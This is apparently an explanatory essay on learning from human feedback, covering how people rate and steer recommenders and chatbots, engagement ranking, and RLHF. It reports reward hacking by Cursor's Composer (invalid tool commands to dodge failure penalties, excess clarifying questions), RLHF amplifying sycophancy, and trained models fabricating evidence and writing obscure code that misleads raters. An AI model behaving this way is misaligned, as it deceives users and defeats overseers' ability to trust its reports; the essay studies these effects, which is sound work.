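Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a mixed model that predicted people's moves much better than either original model, but the robot's guesses about the rules did not improve. They show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want, because some of its accuracy may come from predicting actions that reveal nothing about people's goals. A grid experiment with sixty people can't settle how to interpret the behaviour of millions of chatbot users. But when a developer doesn't know who is teaching, the results favour treating people's actions as ordinary behaviour.

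### Praise as a message

People may not use buttons for praise and blame as the learning algorithm expects. Standard reinforcement learning treats praise as a reward for the learner to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared that account with one in which praise is a message that the action was right.

The two accounts call for different feedback. Someone training a dog to stay on a path might praise it each time it steps back on. A dog that understands the message will stay on the path, but one that only wants to maximise praise can get more by repeatedly stepping off and on again. A trainer who expected the second kind of dog would have to punish each step off the path enough to cancel the praise for returning.

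In one experiment, people gave feedback on a virtual animal's isolated actions, and in the other they gave it while the animal learned over time. According to *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, the results of both fitted the message account better. A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues states the same conclusion in its title, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expected harmless punishments that carried a clear message to be as effective as harmful ones. A thumbs down is a punishment of this kind, since it does a chatbot no harm and only gives it information.

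Because people praise and blame relative to what they expect, the meaning of the message also depends on how good the learner already is. COACH, a learning method that MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, builds this in by reading feedback as

value of this action − average value of what the learner currently does.

Suppose a user rates each answer relative to the chatbot's usual quality. If an answer is worth 5 points and the chatbot's answers are usually worth 3, the user signals +2. A year later, when its answers are usually worth 7, the same user signals −2 for the same answer. A developer who pools the two signals as measures of quality gets zero and learns nothing about the answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of one version of a chatbot may therefore be misleading as training data for the next. Comparisons have less of this problem because the rater judges both answers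 at the same time, so any shared expectation cancels out.

### Users who steer their recommendations

Ordinary users can become teachers without anyone asking them to. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) compares a naive user, who reacts to each item for its own sake, with a strategic user, who also considers what the system will show next.

Suppose a user would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video. They believe that watching it will fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 point each, and that skipping it will bring a mixture of videos worth 2 points each. They therefore expect 3 + 10 = 13 points from watching and 20 from skipping. Even if their belief about the system is wrong, it leads them to skip a video they would have liked, and the system records a lack of interest.

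To test whether people behave this way, the researchers built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. They told about half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. They told a third group nothing about how it learned. The player chose every song at random, so differences in the music couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

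People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard that listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations pressed the buttons for 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to get through the music quickly and give the algorithm more information. The promise of recommendations increased button use more among people who often used music services, who presumably cared more about the recommendations.

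Some participants may have pressed a button just because the instructions mentioned it. This can't fully explain the results, because people told only about listening time pressed the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing. But if people adapt strategically to an algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more to the description of how it learned. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong sign of this. They suggest that people already assume likes matter most and press the like button more whenever they have something to gain.

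Participants also described steering their recommendations. During the experiment, one "liked" a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk music. Another said they "liked" YouTube videos they didn't enjoy and "disliked" ones they did, so that the site couldn't profile them. The researchers estimate that 47% of participants steer their recommendations on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers, the share it labelled as steering varied widely over ten attempts, and the question gave examples of steering.

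Steering also makes it hard to compare two systems. If people press "like" more often under a new algorithm, they may enjoy its choices more or may be working harder to correct it.

### Users who do not know

Chatbot users may be less aware that they are teaching anyone. Someone who works with ChatGPT users' prompts told Cox that those users don't know that people read their chats and wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing them. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, which suggests that their writers didn't expect a human reader. OpenAI doesn't show usernames to its reviewers and uses a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

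This evidence is limited to a few prompts and one worker's impression, so it doesn't show how many users are unaware. It is also more about whether users know that people read their conversations than whether they know about training. A user may know that a company trains on conversations but imagine that only software handles them. That user could try to steer the chatbot but might still type things they would never tell a stranger. Other users may never have thought about training or human readers.

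ChatGPT lets users switch off training on their chats, but such a setting is weak evidence of what users have agreed to. If training is on by default, the data will include many people who never opened the settings. If users have to turn it on themselves, nearly everyone in the data will have made a choice, but they will be an unusual group.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users want to shape the chatbot and will make sure their chats are used for training, and 5% of the other 900 change the training setting, whatever the default is.

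| Starting position of the setting | Users in the data | Share who want to shape the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| On | 955 | 10% |
| Off | 145 | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real conflict between consent and representative data. A developer who asks first gets clear consent, but only from a small, self-selected group with an agenda. If the developer relies on people's inattention instead, the sample is broad, but most of the people in it never decided to take part.

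### Whether to tell people

People behave naturally when they don't know that a machine is learning from them, which is a reason to tell them little. Treiman and colleagues found that the habits people formed while training an AI persisted after the training stopped, which strengthens the case. A prominent notice would also help anyone who wanted to push a chatbot towards their own politics.

But telling people nothing doesn't guarantee that they will behave naturally. The participants whom Cen and colleagues told nothing about the algorithm still acted as though likes mattered. People who don't know how a system learns will guess, and the developer won't know what they guessed. Silence works best on people who suspect nothing, but they are also the most likely to confide something they wouldn't want a contractor to read, and they would have the strongest grounds for complaint if they found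 out.

Steering can also be useful. Someone who enjoys flattery but marks it down, because they don't want a chatbot to flatter everyone, tells the developer something their ordinary behaviour would hide. The bargaining participants also gave up money to make an AI fairer. The danger comes from small groups who steer in a direction that most people would reject, as Tay's abusive users did. Developers can limit how much any one account affects the training and check the data for coordinated campaigns, without hiding from everyone else that they are teaching a machine.

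Telling people is therefore the better policy. A notice can explain that chats train the model, that staff may read them, and how to refuse, without teaching users to steer the model by listing how much each click counts. Consent is then not fully informed, and users who care will still try to work out the rest. A developer should also record which notice each person saw, so it can measure how people's choices changed when the wording changed.

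### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Paid raters already know that they are training a system, so a developer can also teach them how to express their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people choose the way a formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits the way people choose, as researchers usually do.

In one experiment, raters compared two short paths from a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One common formula assumes that raters prefer the path with more points. Another assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one that loses less of the best score still possible.

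Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. On path A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. On path B it makes three moves straight towards the goal. Path A has earned −1 point and path B −3, so the points formula predicts that people will choose A. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, with a best possible total of −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, while B can still reach 44. A's regret is 4 and B's is 0, so the regret formula predicts that people will choose B.

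The researchers taught everyone the rules of the game, then tried several ways to make their choices fit one formula or the other.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards more points | Shift towards less regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it, then tested people on a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
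| Only reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

The reworded questions replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so even a small effect could be worthwhile. Teaching people to calculate regret may have tired them, since those who then moved to a new game reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because people's choices fitted the regret formula fairly well without teaching.

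When people's choices fit the formula more closely, the reward model was usually better, but not always. People the researchers taught to count points followed the points formula more closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to worse play than rewards learned from people without that training. The researchers attribute this to the formula, because choices based only on points can leave the underlying rewards unclear. In Milli and Dragan's work, too, a better account of people's behaviour didn't improve the robot's guesses about what those people wanted.

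For a single chatbot answer, the usual formulas make the same predictions, so this kind of training would change little. It could matter more for AI agents that work through many steps. One coding agent might guess at a fix and get lucky, while another tests its work carefully but fails because a server goes down. Raters who judge results will prefer the first agent, and those who judge decisions will prefer the second. A developer should tell raters which to judge so that they all apply the same standard.

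In the vehicle game, the researchers set the points themselves, so they knew what participants were supposed to value and could check the learned rewards against those points. Nobody has a similar set of points for a chatbot. A company that trains its raters to make choices that fit a formula can measure whether those choices become more predictable, but it can't easily tell whether the raters are expressing their own preferences more clearly or have adopted the company's.

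## Passive users: what clicks, time spent and follow-up messages measure

Unlike paid raters, passive users get no instructions about what to judge. They are only trying to read, watch or get some work done. To learn from their behaviour, a company has to assume that people do what they want. On that assumption, someone who watches a video to the end preferred watching it to anything else they could have done. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference.

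People often use something for reasons other than its quality. Someone may open an app out of habit. A reader who clicks on a vague headline is curious, but finds out only afterwards whether the story is any good. A passenger who watches a dull film to the end may have had nothing better to watch.

The record also depends on which items the system showed and how it displayed them. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose articles from ranked lists in random order. An article's position affected people's choices, so a system that learns from clicks partly learns from its own earlier rankings. In an experiment with 204 participants that also displayed likes, the number of likes affected choices on every topic, even though the researchers had assigned the numbers at random. They had also exaggerated the differences between high and low counts,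 so the effect may be smaller on a real site.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform and bears the result. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. The outcome depends on four quantities:

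- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see one more, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) items, which bring no benefit and still cost W each. This gives

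items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the reflective self always wants five items.

| Feed | Value per item (v) | Chance of "one more" (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 3 | 20% | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| Short clips | 2 | 75% | 8 | 2 |
| Clips that are harder to stop | 2 | 80% | 9 | 1 |
| Clips that are harder still to stop | 2 | 90% | 0 (a visit would last 14) | 0 (a visit would bring −4) |

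The clips are worth less to the user than the articles but keep them on the platform about 50% longer. A platform that can observe only the number of items viewed will replace the articles with clips, then look for clips that are harder to stop watching. Sessions get longer until visiting is no longer worthwhile, and the user quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so it harms them because it misreads their behaviour, not because profit conflicts with their welfare.

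Longer sessions can mean less value even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Someone with a dripping tap might need two clear videos worth 3 points each, for a net benefit of 4 after subtracting 1 point per video. If the platform offers a padded series worth 1.5 points an episode, the same person might need five episodes, for a net benefit of only 2.5.

Content that is harder to stop may still be better for users if it is also more enjoyable. If v is 2 + p, the net benefit rises from 5 when p is zero to about 6.5 when p is 55%, then falls to zero when p is about 90%. Sessions keep getting longer over that range, from 5 items to more than 14, so the platform can't tell from session length alone when to stop raising p. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably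 valuable but hard to put down.

The model may be too optimistic about users. It assumes that they can predict the average result of a visit, so nobody keeps visiting a platform that makes them worse off on average. But someone who underestimates their own impulses might return every day to the clips in the last row and lose 4 points each time. The model also treats only the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which is a value judgement that behavioural data cannot confirm.

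### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting actions such as retweeting, replying or spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for each of them. The researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

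Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. For political tweets, they also judged how hostile the tweet was towards the other side. The table gives the difference in answers between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

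| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ones Twitter chose, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could have been because people chose to follow angry accounts. Here the chronological tweets came from accounts the same people followed, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference in anger.

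Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore make their feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and the feed did not become more one-sided.

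The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the third timeline was drawn from only about twenty tweets. The study also covers a single moment. Over the years, Twitter's ranking may have influenced whom people followed and what those accounts posted, so the chronological tweets may also reflect its effects.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests why people get political posts they don't want. Democrats on X often replied to posts that conflicted with their values in order to challenge them, and the ranking algorithm appeared to show these users more such posts as a result. The data fit this explanation, but the study did not test the cause directly.

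### Why platforms still rank by engagement

Engagement is better at predicting whether people come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had given some users a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In a 2020 experiment, such a feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

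In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to a platform is better evidence of what a user values than staying on it, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Outside the model, people also return out of habit or because their friends use the same platform. The ordinary feeds that were compared with chronological ones also ranked posts by quality and other signals, which could account for some of the difference.

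Longer tests suggest that some engagement later drives users away. In two cases, a two-week test would have favoured the wrong version. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, such as those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered and overtook that of a comparison group within three months.

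Satisfaction is harder to link to ranking. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to lead to what it called "meaningful social interactions". The change led 0.5% more people to give the highest satisfaction rating, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such experiments can miss harm to a small group, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

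People's stated views on ranking also depend on how much they use social media. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Ranking may serve these users well, or they may have come to prefer it because they are used to it.

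### Surveys and "show less" buttons

Platforms can mix other signals into their rankings. Many ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model, much like a chatbot's reward model, to predict how everyone else would answer. Because the sample is random, it isn't biased towards people who click a lot.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation. People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Even so, the predictions can be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

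People can say what they want more directly with buttons such as "show less", but on most platforms only a few percent use such controls. Whether people use a setting can depend more on the default than on what they want. When Meta let people hide the like counts on their posts, 0.72% hid them if they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden if that was the default. Some people also use reports and blocks to affect what others see.

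The few users who press such buttons can still help everyone else. Facebook used clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Platforms continue to add controls, and Instagram users can now choose topics for their main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

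Researchers outside the companies have tested other rankings too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or receive one of five alternatives, such as one that raised posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

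Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not detectably change. More time on X therefore didn't come with a better reported experience, although the experience figure combines all three platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so phones still showed the usual feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes another experiment, in which a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users and very frequent posters reduced toxic content without reducing enjoyment.

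### What users tell a chatbot

Chatbot users often react in words, which can be easier to interpret than a click. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined 223 conversations from a public collection of chats and found 101 instances of such feedback in 77 of them.

| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
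| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining | 13 |
| Thanked or praised the chatbot | 9 |

Users rarely thank a chatbot because, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, thanking it has little practical use, whereas correcting it helps them get a better answer. A lack of thanks therefore doesn't indicate a bad answer. A lack of complaints is only weak evidence of a good answer, since in a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, annotators marked 48 chatbot errors but users gave only 11 pieces of critical feedback. Abandoned chats are even harder to interpret than chats without complaints.

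Finding feedback in large numbers of conversations requires software, which makes mistakes. In the conversations the researchers had checked by hand, their language model flagged 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 were real feedback, and it missed 43 other instances. The researchers still trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers 69% to 82% of the time. However, the original models had not been trained as chatbots, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer like one.

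Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. In one of their two datasets, whose users had mostly come to test chatbots, the requests that led to praise were the lowest in quality. Many came from users who were trying to get past a chatbot's safety rules and praised it for complying. A developer who rewarded all praise would therefore reward those answers too.

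Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on the feedback. When they trained one model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, its score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, with or without the user's complaint, and trained on the results. Including the complaint improved scores on short test questions in three of four comparisons but lowered WildBench scores in all four.

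One reason may be that a complaint often adds a wish that wasn't in the original request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint helps the chatbot serve that user, but the chatbot shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes. An AI filter classified only 48% of the complaints in the paper's data as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

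After removing the rest, they had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. They also did this with 2,000 answers into which they had inserted errors.

| Answers | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 43% | 78% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
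| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

They argue that earlier work undervalued feedback because AI judges can't recognise the improvement it produces. In cases from real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the worse answer in the other cases.

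The results with inserted errors support this argument better than the results from real conversations. In both cases, another AI model assessed whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its assessments agreed well with people's on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the model that checked the revisions.

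Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of such feedback extracted from real chats. They report that it matched or beat conventional reward models and that its quality improved as the number of users grew.

Acts such as copying an answer are more common than comments but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied users may not copy an answer, and that some answers invite copying more than others. Suppose code satisfies 50% of the users who ask for it, and 80% of those satisfied users copy it. Explanations satisfy 90%, but only 10% of those satisfied users copy them. If nobody copies an answer they dislike, users copy 40% of the code and 9% of the explanations. A developer who treats copying as approval will conclude that the code is much better, even though it satisfies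 a much smaller share of users.

### Whether a programmer keeps the code

Code editors offer clearer evidence, because the programmer's options are easier to identify. The AI code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion, or ignore it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor uses these responses for training.

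In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model trained on this reward should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The points chosen therefore determine how often the software interrupts people. Cursor used this approach to train a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

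Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can use users' responses to produce a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures are probably close to the ones Cursor used for training, so they don't show independently that the code was better, and a programmer may keep code with a bug that nobody has found.

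Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad results.

In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

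Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are using the model, because they notice when their work doesn't get done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model. In both of their examples the reward failed to do this, and Cursor's staff had to change it. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours between responses from the user, who will then judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Each response will be clearer evidence about the result, but there will be fewer of them, and it will be harder to tell which of the model's many steps led to the user's approval.

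## How training exploits what raters get wrong

Composer exploited gaps in a reward that Cursor's staff set by hand. A reward learned from raters' judgements also has gaps, wherever raters tend to make the same mistake. Training can make the chatbot repeat that mistake far more often than the raters did.

### How a small bias grows

Ideal training makes an answer's new probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/τ), and a smaller τ lets the policy move further from its starting point. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and half of a model's answers agree with it. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the answers that agree get 0.5 more reward but are otherwise equally good. If τ is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the share of answers that agree rises from 50% to about 88%.

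The raters were much less one-sided than that. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means they picked the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

| τ | Agreement after training, if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 89% |

When the starting model agrees half the time and τ is 1, the trained policy agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. At lower values of τ, it agrees more often than the raters preferred. Developers still have reason to lower τ, because doing so also strengthens accuracy, clarity and everything else raters reward.

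Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the policy, by sampling several answers and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N, has a similar effect. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, picking the best of four would raise agreement from 50% to 94%.

### When training makes a chatbot more sycophantic

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues traced it to preference data. They found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

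That showed a bias in the data, but not when training would strengthen it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. They divide the possible answers to a mistaken user into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. If a share p of the starting model's answers agree, the ideal trained policy changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M.

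Here M is the average of exp(reward/τ) over all the starting model's answers, and M_agree and M_correct are the same average over the agreeing answers and the corrections. In the example above, M_agree is 7.4, M_correct is 1 and M is 4.2, so agreement rises by 38 percentage points. Agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. The change is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so a modest bias does little harm to a model that already corrects nearly every mistake.

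When τ is large, the policy moves only a little, toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward. When τ is small, a few very high-scoring answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a beautifully written flattery, scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. If half the answers agree before training, training with τ at 2 lowers that share to 45%, but training with τ at 0.5 raises it to 85%. A developer who tested only τ at 2 would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

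Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the votes but have a slightly lower average reward than corrections, because the strongly negative log-odds in the tenth pair outweigh the small positive log-odds in the other nine.

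This bias favours whatever the user believes, so a dataset balanced between political sides can still contain it. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A developer could test this by asking a second group to rate the same answers.

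### How often the reward favours agreement

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that supported the user scored higher on average.

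Corrections therefore scored higher than agreement on most prompts. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving a model different instructions, and the instruction to support the user may have led to a warmer or more assertive style that raised the scores by itself. They didn't control for length either. One of the three sample prompts in the paper asks for the chatbot's favourite colour, which the user can hardly be mistaken about.

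In a second experiment, the researchers applied best-of-N to another model's answers. As they sampled more answers, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on the other prompts. This is expected, since the same reward model picked the answers, but it shows that the measured gap also applies to text from a different model. A version of that model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF, but it was probably trained with a different reward model, so the measured gaps may not explain the difference.

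Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user:

penalty = τ × log(M_agree / M_correct),

or nothing if this is negative. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the raters' bonus for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep most of what the policy learned about other qualities.

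They haven't trained a model this way. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar agreement score, so the general idea works. In practice, a developer needs software that recognises agreement, including agreement a chatbot conveys by leaving out inconvenient facts, and training will exploit whatever the software misses. The developer also has to know which users are mistaken, since a penalty on all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict people who are right. The correction only stops sycophancy from rising, so a starting model that agrees with half of its users' mistakes will still do so afterwards.

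### Do people accept more wrong answers after RLHF?

A wrong answer can win approval by agreeing with the user or by sounding right. Sharma and colleagues had tested whether a model could mislead people when told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model would learn to do so from RLHF alone.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 native English speakers through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the story. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the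 program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a couple of simple tests.

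| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before RLHF. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tried.

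When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reward was faulty. During training, the software cut each story off after about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the average story had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given only the argument, not the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether it was true. In the critics' rerun, the trained model gave the same letter,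 A or B, about 98% of the time.

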